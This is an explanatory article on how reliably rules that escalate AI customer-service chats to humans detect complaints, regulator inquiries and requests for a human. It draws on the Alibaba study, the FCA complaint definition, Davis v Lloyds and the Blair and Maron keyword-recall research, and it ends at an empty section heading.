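# Reliability of natural-language escalation triggers under paraphrase and adversarial users

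## What is an escalation trigger, and why do its misses matter?

An escalation trigger is a rule that makes an AI system pass a conversation to a human, or alert one, when the conversation meets a stated condition. Companies use these rules in customer service, where an AI assistant answers routine questions and staff handle whatever the company does not want a machine to settle. Suppose a bank instructs its assistant to hand over any conversation in which a customer complains or a regulator makes an inquiry. A customer then writes, "Third month in a row you've taken the $12 fee, and two of your people told me it was sorted. Why am I still banking here?" Almost anyone at the bank would read that as a complaint, though it does not contain the words "complaint", "dispute" or "unhappy". If the assistant replies by explaining how the monthly fee works, the trigger has failed, and the trigger's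 records will show nothing unusual.

"The customer is complaining" is a semantic condition, which means that whether it holds depends on the meaning of the message, however it is worded. The bank wants such a rule because nobody can list in advance all the ways a custommight express a grievance. That variety also makes the rule hard to check, because people reword things, hint at them, or leave out the fact that matters. A few choose their words with the trigger in mind, either to reach a human faster or to keep humans away. Exactly where a complaint begins is a hard question and partly a legal one, but for the basic measurements it is enough to assume that competent reviewers who read a whole conversation can agree on whether it contains a complaint.

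### Counting what the trigger catches

A conversation that meets the condition is a true case. If the trigger stays silent on a true case, that is a miss, or false negative. If it fires on a conversation that does not meet the condition, that is a false alarm, or false positive. Three ratios follow:

- Recall is the share of true cases on which the trigger fires.
- Precision is the share of firings that are true cases.
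- The base rate is the share of all conversations that meet the condition.

Suppose the bank's assistant holds 100,000 conversations in a month and the complaint trigger fires on 1,200 of them. Staff read all 1,200 and find 900 real complaints and 300 false alarms. Precision is 900/1,200, or 75%. Recall is 900 divided by the number of complaints in all 100,000 conversations, which is unknown because nobody has read the 98,800 where the trigger didn't fire. To estimate recall, the bank has to examine unflagged conversations too, which is laborious when real complaints are rare.

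The same 1,200 firings and 900 hits are compatible with very different triggers:

| Complaints in the month | Base rate | Misses | Recall | Complaints among silent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 90% | about 1 in 990 |
| 1,800 | 1.8% | 900 | 50% | about 1 in 110 |
| 7,000 | 7% | 6,100 | 13% | about 1 in 16 |

The last row is plausible. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Chats categorized as "complaint" made up 5.7% of the total in the first half of August 2024 and 7.0% in the second half. A bank's assistant may well see a lower rate, because the category is Alibaba's own and a simpler chatbot had already dealt with many of the easy questions. A bank can't tell which row applies to it without measuring its own base rate.

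Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. If 1% of conversations are complaints, a trigger that never fires is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. In the middle row of the table, the bank's trigger makes 1,200 errors (300 false alarms and 900 misses) and is 98.8% accurate, only slightly above the 98.2% for a trigger that never fires. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.8% accuracy for this trigger even though it misses half the complaints.

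A low base rate also reduces precision. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contained complaints, a trigger that wrongly fired on 1% of the other 99,000 would raise 990 false alarms, so about half its firings would be wrong even if it caught every complaint. The natural response is to make the trigger stricter, which usually raises precision but lowers recall. A team that reviews only the firings will see fewer false alarms but won't see the additional complaints the trigger missed.

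### Keyword, classifier and LLM-judge triggers

A keyword trigger fires when listed words or patterns appear, such as "complaint", "ombudsman" or "speak to a manager". It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can read the list and see why it fired.

A classifier trigger uses a model trained on labelled examples, in this case past conversations that people have marked as complaints or not. The model gives each new conversation a score, and the trigger fires when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more complaints but also flags more conversations that are not complaints.

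An LLM-judge trigger uses a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, to check whether the conversation meets the written condition. The judge can be a separate model or the assistant itself, following a line in its instructions. The bank can change the rule by rewriting a sentence.

Much of the published evidence on all of these comes from related tasks, especially safety moderation, in which a system screens messages for harmful content. Applying these results to complaints requires some care.

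### What a miss costs

At five minutes each, the 300 false alarms in the bank's month take 25 hours of staff time, and a manager can see every one. A miss first affects the customer, who keeps talking to an assistant that cannot help. It affects the bank later, perhaps through a closed account or a letter from a lawyer, or sometimes not at all.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described this failure in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023). Much of the American banking industry then ran its chatbots on decision trees or keyword lists, and the CFPB warned that "only specific words or syntax may trigger the recognition of a dispute". It argued that when a chatbot doesn't recognise a dispute, an error can go uncorrected and lead to worse problems, and the bank may fail to notice that a customer is invoking rights under federal law. The CFPB also thought the problem was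 worse for people with limited English. It quoted a complaint from a customer who had a credit-card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles.

This makes the failure plausible but cannot show how common it is, because the Bureau worked from complaints that people chose to send in. Its main example of a mishandled dispute is also a different sort of failure, because the chat agents recognised the dispute and twice promised the customer that they would open one, but it never appeared.

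The warning is now more a historical document than current policy. The report never bound anyone, and the Bureau disclaimed any new obligation in an endnote. The chatbot report was not among the 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew in May 2025 through the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), but the Bureau announced in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statute requires. The CFPB's press release on the report is now marked "archived content." In August 2026 the Bureau said it would stop publishing consumers' complaint narratives because they are one-sided, as Berry reported in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026). The 2023 warning was based on narratives of that kind. Banks' duties to respond to disputes, however, come from federal law and do not depend on the report.

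From 1 January 2027, a California law on access to human customer service agents, AB 1609, will apply to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, *California legislation end of session check in*, these businesses must offer a website feature for requesting a human agent during business hours, and must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. A button would make the request unambiguous, but a business that also takes requests typed into the chat needs a trigger that recognises "is there anybody real there?" as a request for a human agent.

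Alibaba's experiment measured a related problem, triggers that fire late. The company randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers to two groups. For the second half of August 2024, 302 of them supervised an LLM-based agent that handled standardised problems, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent was eligible for only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data. Two algorithms monitored its conversations, both of them escalation triggers with semantic conditions. One checked for language that signalled frustration or other negative emotion, and the other for requests that had drifted beyond what the agent could do. Workers could also step in on their own judgement.

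To compare these routes, Wang and colleagues paired each supervised chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They matched on twelve variables, including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past record. The figures below are differences from those human-only chats. The researchers modeled the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages (such as 40.8% for the frustration group); the table shows the exact conversions.

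| How the chat reached a human | Chats | Duration | Customers returning with the same issue within 7 days | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detected a request beyond the agent | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Monitor detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
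| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

When the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, a human could rescue the chat, though it took some extra time. When the monitor had detected frustration, the human did worse on every measure. Those escalations tended to come late in the conversation, after bad feeling had built up, whereas workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier. Workers who took over after frustration was detected also seem to have tried less hard. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over, against roughly 10 in the other two groups, and an LLM grader judged 44% of them proactive, against about 57%. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers hold back effort once a chat looks unlikely to recover, which happens when the algorithm misses the early signs of frustration.

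That reading is sensible, but the size of the effect is open to some doubt. Alibaba randomised workers but did not randomise types of escalation. A chat enters the frustration row only if the customer became frustrated during it, while its matched chat began with a customer in a similar mood whose frustration may or may not have grown. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if help had come promptly, so the harm from delay alone is probably smaller than 0.93 points. Customers also rated only 446 of the 1,908 chats in that comparison.

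Late triggers still complicate the bank's count. Suppose the trigger fires on a customer's eighth message, after seven useless replies. Reviewers who count by conversation will record a hit, even though the customer has already experienced most of what they would have in a miss. Reviewers should therefore report how long the trigger took to fire alongside recall by conversation.

The Alibaba data also show why a bank should not let one condition stand in for another, such as anger for a complaint. Only about 4.5% of the chats in the frustration row fell into Alibaba's "complaint" category. By the published shares, they were about 43 of the roughly 275 complaint chats that the agent handled in the matched sample. Nearly all the rest reached a human because the request was beyond the agent or because a worker stepped in. Some of those customers may also have been angry but reached a human by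 one of these routes first. Even so, an anger detector alone could have left many of them with the agent.

The table's last row includes any customers whose frustration both the monitor and the supervising worker missed, and whose requests never exceeded the agent's abilities. Ratings in that row fell by 0.86 points, almost as much as in the frustration row. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's communication style, since these customers came back with the same problem no more often than usual. They may be right, but the row's average combines satisfied customers who got a quick answer with any who gave up, so a few hundred missed escalations could produce the same low ratings.

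## When is a message a complaint or a regulator's inquiry if it does not say so?

The bank cannot calculate recall until someone decides which of its 100,000 conversations contained a complaint. Reviewers who define a complaint differently will get different recall figures for the same trigger. Britain has a detailed legal definition of a complaint and a court judgment on how to interpret it, so its rules are a good starting point even for a bank elsewhere.

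### The British definition, clause by clause

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The glossary of its rulebook defines *complaint* in one sentence containing six conditions. The messages in the right-hand column are invented.

| Clause | Effect | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction" | Any wording and any channel will do, but the customer has to express something | "I'm fed up with this" can count. Closing the account without a word does not |
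| "whether justified or not" | The bank does not check the facts first | A customer who misread a statement can still be complaining |
| "from, or on behalf of, a person" | The writer need not be the customer | "My dad's been charged twice and he's worried sick" |
| "about the provision of, or failure to provide, a financial service" | The subject matters. The clause also covers claims management services and certain decisions on compensation | "You refused my overdraft for no reason" can count. "Your adverts are irritating" does not |
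| alleges that the complainant "has suffered (or may suffer)" harm | The harm is financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience | "That's another £12 gone" alleges a loss. "I hate the app's new colours" does not |
| relates to an activity that the Financial Ombudsman Service can rule on | The Ombudsman settles disputes between customers and firms | Few customers would know whether their case qualifies |

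The word "material" qualifies distress and inconvenience but not financial loss, so on a plain reading even a £12 loss is enough. The earlier example, in which a customer asked "Why am I still banking here?" after a third monthly fee, would meet every clause if the account were British.

The FCA's threshold for a complaint varies across its rulebook. Some parts drop the Ombudsman clause, and for one class of retail investment, the firm must treat any expression of dissatisfaction with its conduct as a complaint, even if the customer alleges no harm. A bank therefore has to choose a definition before it counts complaints. Suppose its reviewers find 1,800 conversations in which customers express dissatisfaction with the service, and the trigger fires 1,200 times and catches 900 of them. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 75%. If only 1,000 of the 1,800 also allege harm, and the trigger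 catches 700 of those, the same trigger has 70% recall and 58% precision under the stricter definition.

The looser version is better for the trigger. Staff should decide whether the Ombudsman has jurisdiction, and they can dismiss a grumble in a minute if it doesn't meet the legal definition.

### What a reasonable recipient would understand

Lord Justice Lewison (2021) set out in *Davis v Lloyds Bank* how to apply the definition to real correspondence, and the other two Court of Appeal judges agreed. Clive Davis had bought two interest rate swaps from Lloyds, in 2002 and 2005, which protected him against rising interest rates but left him worse off when rates fell. After the regulator found serious failings in how banks had sold such products, Lloyds agreed to review its past sales and invited Davis to take part. He was unhappy with the outcome for the 2005 swap and sued over how Lloyds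 had conducted the review. The rules he relied on applied only if he had made a complaint.

His main evidence was an email of 4 November 2013, in which he asked himself whether he would have been better off without the swaps and answered "emphatically yes". He called them the wrong instruments and asked why the bank had never offered him a more suitable one. Lewison held that the email was not a complaint, though many people would call it one. He found that it lacked two of the three elements he drew from the definition: an expression of dissatisfaction, a financial service as its subject, and an allegation of loss.

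On dissatisfaction, Lewison compared the swap to fire insurance. A homeowner whose house does not burn down would have been richer without the policy, but is not unhappy with it for that reason. On loss, Davis had written that he and the bank could now work out how far his net worth had suffered, "if at all", which left open whether he had lost anything. His barrister pointed to the words "may suffer", but Lewison read them as referring to future loss, not doubt about past loss.

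The general test was what a reasonable recipient would understand the message or series of messages to mean. Context was "of the utmost importance", and in this case Davis was answering the bank's invitation to send information for a review, which customers like him could join without making a complaint. Several messages may together make up one complaint, but Lewison would not allow a claimant to build one out of a "mosaic of acontextual statements". He insisted on reading the messages in the order the bank received them.

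This is awkward for a trigger that reads one message at a time. Suppose a customer sends these in the course of a chat:

- "What's the £12 on the 3rd for?"
- "And the one in September?"
- "The person I spoke to in August said that had stopped."

Each is a question or a plain statement of fact, but a reasonable recipient who read them in order would understand that the bank has kept taking money after promising to stop. A trigger that judges each line alone will probably not fire. It can also mistake an answer to a question for a complaint, as when a customer writes "I'd have been better off without it" after the assistant asks whether their travel insurance saved them any money.

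Giving the trigger more text solves only part of the problem. An LLM judge with two years of a customer's chats, told to look for signs of a complaint, could combine a grumble about queues in March and a question about fees in November into a complaint. Lewison ruled out this kind of mosaic because a firm normally has eight weeks from receiving a complaint to send its final response, so it needs to know when the complaint arrived "without a retrospective sift through a mass of material". Reviewers can apply the same approach by reading the conversation in order, including the assistant's replies, and stopping after each customer message to ask whether a reasonable recipient would by now understand that the customer is complaining. The first message for which the answer is yes gives both the label and the starting point for measuring delay.

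Sometimes one conversation is not enough to identify a complaint. Davis relied on emails he sent over seven months, and a bank's customers can likewise spread a grievance across several chats. A trigger that checks only the current chat will miss a complaint that depends on an earlier one, and so will a reviewer who reads only that chat.

The case also gives a reason not to treat the bank's own complaints log as a set of correct labels, since the log records what staff decided to file, for whatever reason. In June 2014 Lloyds wrote to Davis under the heading "Complaint" and said that it had logged one. He replied that he was not sure why the bank thought he was unhappy. Seven years later the court agreed with Lloyds that the logged matter was about the scope of the review and so fell outside the definition.

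*Davis* gives banks limited guidance on escalation. The court was deciding whether a legal duty had arisen in an unusual setting, a review that the bank itself had started, and did not consider when an automated system should bring in a person. A customer who writes unprompted that a product was wrong for them, and asks why nobody offered a better one, should get a human whether or not the message meets the definition.

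### Reworded, implied and concealed

People can avoid the obvious words in three quite different ways, and the invented messages below show each of them for two conditions.

| | The customer is complaining | A regulator is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | "I want to make a complaint about the monthly fee." | "This is a regulatory inquiry about your monthly fee." |
| Reworded | "I'm really not happy that you keep charging me this." | "I supervise banks for the FCA and I need to know how you apply this fee." |
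| Implied | "Third month in a row. Two of your people told me it was sorted." | "Further to our inspection on Tuesday, we still need the fee figures for the file." |
| Concealed | "How do I close my account?" (the fee is the reason, but the customer keeps that back) | "Is there a monthly fee on this account?" (the writer is testing the bank for the regulator) |

In a reworded case, the text states the deciding fact in other words. In an implied case, the reader has to infer it. Linguists distinguish the two by checking whether the writer could take the point back without self-contradiction. "I'm not happy that you keep charging me, not that I mind" contradicts itself. "Third month in a row, not that I mind" is odd but coherent, so the displeasure was implied. In a concealed case, the text contains no evidence of the deciding fact.

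Under the British definition, a complaint can never be fully concealed, because the customer must communicate the dissatisfaction to the firm, a point Lewison thought obvious. A customer who only asks how to close an account may be furious but has not complained, so reviewers should not count that conversation as a true case. The exception is a customer who complained by phone yesterday and is following up in the chat today. The complaint is then in the bank's records, and the trigger needs access to them. The trigger "a regulator is asking" depends on who the writer is, which the writer can easily leave out.

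Implied complaints are common. Linguists treat complaining as a speech act, which is something a person does by speaking, like promising or apologising. Jin and Aletras (2021), in *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media*, took over a scale from the linguist Anna Trosborg, who divides complaints by how far the speaker goes in holding someone responsible. In a bank's chat the four levels might look like this:

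- No explicit reproach: "There seems to be another £12 charge on here."
- Disapproval: "This fee is really disappointing."
- Accusation: "You charged me again after saying you'd stop."
- Blame: "Your carelessness made my rent bounce."

Jin and Aletras had volunteers sort 1,235 English tweets that earlier researchers had identified as complaints. Of these, 35.2% contained no explicit reproach, 30.6% expressed disapproval, and 34.2% accused or blamed someone. A trigger built to detect accusations would therefore miss roughly two thirds of them. The proportions may be different in a private chat with a bank, since people who tweet at a company have an audience. Politeness also matters, because complaints threaten what linguists call face, the standing that people try to preserve for themselves and each other. Speakers decide how strongly to complain partly by how much they are willing to threaten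 it. Customers may be blunter with a machine, which has no face to lose, but they may also not bother to spell out a grievance to it.

The linguists define complaints more broadly than the FCA does. In one tweet from the "no explicit reproach" group, a user asked whether a company was following them, because they seemed unable to send it a direct message. A similar banking message would be "I can't seem to log in, is it just me?" The customer hints at a gap between what they expected and what happened, but hardly alleges material inconvenience. A bank that uses complaint data from linguistics will therefore test its trigger on many messages that its own definition would exclude.

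A system that misses an implied complaint will often give a sensible answer to the literal words. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) distinguishes indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and remarks that convey a feeling or judgement. "Why am I still banking here?" is phrased as a request for information, and an assistant that takes it literally will list the benefits of the account. According to the paper, many language models still interpret messages literally when the meaning depends on context, though larger models come closer to human interpretation.

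### Who is asking?

"A regulator is asking" is often a condition about the sender's identity, which makes it a different kind of condition from "the customer is complaining".

An official may write informally, for example "Hi, it's Dana from FCA supervision, any chance of the Q3 fee complaints by Friday?" Such a message doesn't need a letterhead, statute or case number to be a regulator's inquiry. The FCA tells firms that it may ask for information by telephone, in meetings or in writing, including electronically, and that it prefers to work cooperatively before using its legal powers. It expects truthful, full and prompt answers to reasonable questions. A trigger can't rely on the sender's email domain either, because the FCA appoints outsiders for some of its monitoring and may pass on questions for other regulators, including foreign ones. The trigger should fire on any claim to be an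 official, true or false, because the bank also wants a person to check whether someone like Dana is a fraudster.

Some people ask pointed questions without stating their role, such as "How many customers disputed this fee last quarter, and what share did you refund?" Ordinary customers rarely want to know that. The writer could be an official, but could equally be a journalist, a lawyer, a student or a competitor. If 100 such messages arrive in a year and officials sent five, a reviewer who labels them all as regulator inquiries will be wrong 95 times, and one who labels none will miss all five. Reading more carefully won't help, because the text doesn't show who the writer is. A better rule covers anyone who asks for complaint statistics or internal policies, whoever they are, so that reviewers can tell from the message alone whether it applies.

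The third writer is a covert tester. The FCA's *Mystery shopping* guidance says that its representatives, or people hired through a market research firm, may approach a firm posing as potential customers. The FCA explains that it is very hard to establish afterwards what a firm told a genuine customer, whereas a tester can record it. The FCA may use the results in supervision and enforcement. Its predecessor, the FSA, once used 231 mystery shops to assess six major retail banking firms, with testers posing as people with a lump sum to invest. Those tests were about advice, but the current guidance does not limit the method to conversations with staff.

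Could a trigger spot such a tester from the text? If the tester does the job perfectly, it cannot, and the argument is short.

1. A text-only trigger has nothing to go on except the text. For any given text it has some fixed chance of firing, which is 0 or 1 for a keyword list and may lie in between for an LLM judge whose answers vary from run to run.
2. A perfect tester writes exactly what some customer would have written, so the trigger has the same chance of firing on both.
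3. If testers as a group send the same mix of messages as customers, the trigger will fire on the same share of each group.
4. Its recall on testers therefore equals the share of ordinary customers it escalates, and its precision equals the base rate of testers.

Suppose that 20 of the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations come from testers, and that the trigger cannot distinguish them from the rest. If it fires on 1,200 conversations, it will catch an average of 0.24 of the 20. To catch 18, it would have to escalate about 90,000 conversations, which would effectively shut the assistant down.

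Real testers work from scripts, and their questions may be a little tidier than customers' questions. A trigger can use this difference to detect testers, but only to a limited extent. If *d* is the largest gap, across all possible sets of messages, between how often testers and customers write a message from the set, then recall on testers is at most the share of customers escalated plus *d*. With a gap of 10 percentage points and a trigger that fires on 1% of customers, recall is at most 11%.

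It would be a bad idea for the bank to look for testers using signals beyond the text, such as account age or identical questions from several new customers, though this might catch some of them. The FCA sends testers to learn what a firm normally does, and a bank that routes suspected testers to its best staff is hiding that from a regulator it has a duty to be open with.

That leaves two sound kinds of rule. The bank can escalate by subject, so that anyone who asks whether an investment suits them gets a human. For subjects it leaves to the assistant, it can treat everyone alike and make sure it would be content for a regulator to hear the answers. Either way, the recall figure for "a regulator is asking" should not include covert testers, because no text-only trigger could catch them except by chance. Test customers can still help a bank measure recall on other conditions.

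### Asking for data and asking for a human

Some conditions are easier to specify because the law defines them by what the person asks for. In Britain anyone may ask an organisation for a copy of the personal information it holds about them. *A guide to subject access*, updated in July 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, treats a request as valid if it is clear that the person is asking for their own information. They need not use particular words, mention any law or write to a particular contact, and they may ask aloud or over social media. "Can you send me everything you've got on me, call notes included?" is enough. The organisation normally has one month to comply, including any time the request sits unnoticed in a chat.

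Such a request does not have to express displeasure or allege harm, so reviewers have less to interpret than with a complaint. But the ICO's test, read literally, also covers "What's my balance?", which the assistant can answer immediately, so the bank has to write a narrower condition for escalation, such as a request for copies of records or for everything the bank holds about the customer.

A message can be both a request for data and a complaint. A law firm's commentary on *Davis*, published by Mondaq, concluded that most bare requests for data do not qualify as complaints. But "Send me all my records, I want to see how you managed to lose £600 of my money" is both, so a trigger that can assign only one category will miss either the request or the complaint.

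A request for a human is simpler still, and from January 2027 it will start a 15-minute deadline in California. The text of the statute, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), partly settles what counts as a request. A business meets its duty to offer a feature for such requests if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". The deadline applies to requests made through that feature. "Agent please" is surely a commonly understood command. "Is there anybody real there?" is less certain, particularly if the business has also put a button on the screen, and the statute doesn't list qualifying phrases.

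It does limit a business's liability for a single miss. Commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance count as good faith, and only public prosecutors can sue. The deadline does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation, the figure PYMNTS gave, but $10,000 for each later one. A business that has never checked how many requests its trigger misses would have a harder time arguing that its standards were reasonable.

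The European Union already has a similar right for financial services. Under a directive adopted in 2023, consumers who deal with a firm through online tools may request and obtain human intervention before they sign a contract (Council of the EU, 2023). After signing, they may do so "in justified cases", and the preamble gives renewals, major difficulties and questions about the terms as examples. The rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to the dates in EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland signed its own version two weeks later, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

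So under the EU rule, "Can I talk to someone?" is always a true case when it comes from a person considering a loan. When it comes from an existing borrower, it depends on the reason, which the message does not give. A trigger could check the customer's account and then assess whether the case is justified, but connecting everyone who asks is simpler and avoids a second judgment that could be wrong. Reviewers then only need to distinguish requests for a person from mentions of one. For example, "A real person told me last week that this was fixed" is not a request for a human, though it may well be a complaint.

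### When the reviewers disagree

Even with a written standard, competent people will label some conversations differently, which limits the recall that anyone can measure. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100,000 conversations and each marks 1,000 as complaints, with 800 in common. If one reviewer's labels are treated as correct, the other reviewer's recall is 80%. A trigger with 80% recall against those labels may therefore be as good as a human reviewer, while one with 95% recall has probably picked up the habits of the person who did the labelling.

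Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the two reviewers above, kappa is 0.80, almost equal to the share of one reviewer's cases that the other also marked. The two figures are this close when the condition is rare and both reviewers mark the same number of cases.

Jin and Aletras had three people label each tweet and reported a kappa of 0.64. The labellers put 18.5% of disapproval tweets and 8.9% of accusation tweets under "no explicit reproach". These figures measure agreement on the severity of tweets already taken to be complaints, not how well people tell complaints from other messages. Telling them apart could be easier, since there are only two options, or harder, since the labellers would see all the borderline messages that the earlier selection had removed. If two of the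 bank's reviewers reached only 0.64, about 64% of the messages that one marked as complaints would also be marked by the other.

Relying on a single reviewer's labels can make a trigger's recall look much lower than it is. Assume that 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations are complaints by the standard a careful panel would apply. The reviewer recognises 900 of them and wrongly marks only 0.5% of the other 99,000, which adds 495 and brings the total to 1,395 labels. A trigger that fired on all 1,000 complaints and nothing else would match 900 of those labels, so its measured recall would be 65%.

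Most of the damage comes from the 495 wrong marks. Having a second person check everything the first one marked removes careless errors with little effort. But if the bank keeps only the conversations on which both agree, it also discards genuine complaints that one of them missed. Those are likely to be implied complaints, which are also hard for triggers to detect, so an ordinary trigger will look better than it is.

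More reviewers won't settle every case, either. Some messages are ambiguous by any standard, and Davis's email was clear enough to the judges but not to the barrister who argued for him. It is better to group the disputed conversations separately and report recall for each group. A trigger that catches 95% of the agreed complaints and 40% of the disputed ones needs different work from one that catches 70% of both, although the two could have the same overall recall, depending on the mix of cases.

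## How much do keyword triggers miss?

A keyword trigger compares the characters in a message with a list and fires on a match, so anyone can work out by hand what it will do. Most lists contain more than whole words. Stemming cuts a word to its root, so "complain" also matches "complained" and "complaints". Patterns allow for variable text, such as any amount of money followed by "fee". A list can also require two words together, or ignore a word when another is present.

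In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) needed most of these techniques to build a list of suicide-related terms to match against what teenagers type on their phones. They matched "OD", for overdose, only as a separate word, because the same letters occur in "good". They replaced "hang" with phrases such as "hang myself" so that "hang out" would not match, and they counted "pill" only alongside a word such as "die".

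Suppose the bank starts with three words, "complaint", "lawyer" and "ombudsman", and later adds "not happy".

| Message | Complaint? | Three words | With "not happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to make a complaint about this fee." | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| "Refund me by Friday or you'll hear from my lawyer." | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| "I'm really not happy that you keep charging me this." | Yes | Miss | Fires |
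| "Third month in a row. Two of your people told me it was sorted." | Yes | Miss | Miss |
| "My lawyer needs a statement for the house purchase. Where do I get one?" | No | False alarm | False alarm |
| "I'm not happy with my old phone. How do I move the app to a new one?" | No | Silent | False alarm |

The addition raises recall from 50% to 75% and lowers precision from 67% to 60%. Adding "sorted" would catch the fourth message, but also every message that says "all sorted now, thanks". Exclusions can block messages that should be escalated. If the bank ignores "lawyer" whenever "house" appears, the fifth message no longer sets off the trigger, but "My lawyer says your delay cost us the house" doesn't either.

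### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

The classic measurement of what keywords miss is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). It tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words, on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. A company had assembled them to defend a lawsuit over the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system.

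The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information and said at the start that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each. Two paralegals turned the requests into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they were willing to state in writing that they were satisfied.

Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant (precision), but the searches found only 20% of all the relevant documents (recall). Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. For about half the requests, precision was above 80% but recall was 20% or lower.

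The lawyers hadn't noticed the misses because they saw only what the searches retrieved, and most of it was useful. A bank that reviews only what its trigger flags is in the same position. The paralegals were not clearly to blame for the low recall. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance.

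Blair and Maron had to look for missing documents where misses were likely. Blair later explained in *STAIRS Redux* (1996) that fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, and that a random sample from the whole collection turned up no missed ones. So if a search had required four terms, Blair and Maron randomly sampled documents that contained three of the terms but not the fourth, as well as other partial matches. They also tried synonyms. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that their own searches had missed these documents.

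The recall figures are upper limits, apart from sampling error, because nobody counted relevant documents outside the sampled sets. If a search found 30 relevant documents and the sampled sets held an estimated 120 more, recall would be at most 30/150, or 20%. Another 50 relevant documents elsewhere would reduce it to 15%.

### Other people's words

Blair and Maron argued that the searches missed documents because searchers cannot foresee the words other people will choose. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. Many of the documents they missed used "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty" instead, often without the names. Critics tended to write "accident", while people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting about the accident began with "We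 all know why we're here" instead of naming it.

For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They found documents that called one device, the "trap correction", by four other names, including "wire warp" and "air truck". That search took more than 40 hours, and they stopped only because they ran out of time.

A list of synonyms did not help. According to Blair, an engineer had spent 18 months and about $150,000 of company money building one for STAIRS, but it never found a relevant document that ordinary searches had missed. It linked engineering terms, but the lawyers needed to know the different ways people had talked about the legal issues.

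The searches were also narrow. Some single words matched more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals often required four or five terms at once. If each of five words appears in 70% of the relevant documents, independently of the others, only 17% of those documents contain all five. Blair and Maron also allowed for the chance that the searcher would think of each word. If that chance is also 70%, the search finds less than 3% of the relevant documents.

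### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought these results were normal and even rather good. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he pointed out that searchers can gain recall but lose precision by adding stems and synonyms, or do the reverse by requiring phrases. His main comparison was with Medlars, a medical literature service whose articles experts had indexed by hand.

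| Medlars searches | Recall | Precision | Documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| Medium | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| Broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |

The lawyers' results are almost the same as those in the first row. Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it against STAIRS. He cited a NASA test on 44,000 documents in which searching the words of titles and abstracts gave 78% recall, compared with 56% for searching index terms that experts had assigned.

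Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in 1990. In his 1996 paper, Blair acknowledged that they had not compared STAIRS with manual indexing, but maintained that 20% recall was a best case for the system. The lawyers and paralegals had personally selected every document in the collection, and IBM used them to demonstrate STAIRS to customers. Blair also warned that measured recall depends on how hard the evaluator looks for misses, so a careless evaluator will report a high figure.

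Salton's argument about indexing was stronger, since Blair and Maron had no data on it. But his objection doesn't account for the gap between the 20% of relevant documents the lawyers had found and the 75% they thought they had found. He also showed that closing such a gap can bring in many more irrelevant documents. The broad Medlars searches retrieved about twelve times as many documents as the narrow ones, but only about four times as many relevant ones.

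The 20% figure does not transfer to a bank's chats. The lawyers needed a new search for every topic and usually required a document to contain several words at once. A trigger uses the same list for months and can fire on any single entry, and staff can add a phrase when they find a miss. But a STAIRS document averaged about 10,000 characters, which gave a keyword many chances to appear, while a customer may type only one line. The vocabulary problem still applies, since a customer who wants to stay polite may well write "a bit of a mix-up with the fee", much as the engineers wrote "unfortunate situation".

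### Recent figures from messages about distress

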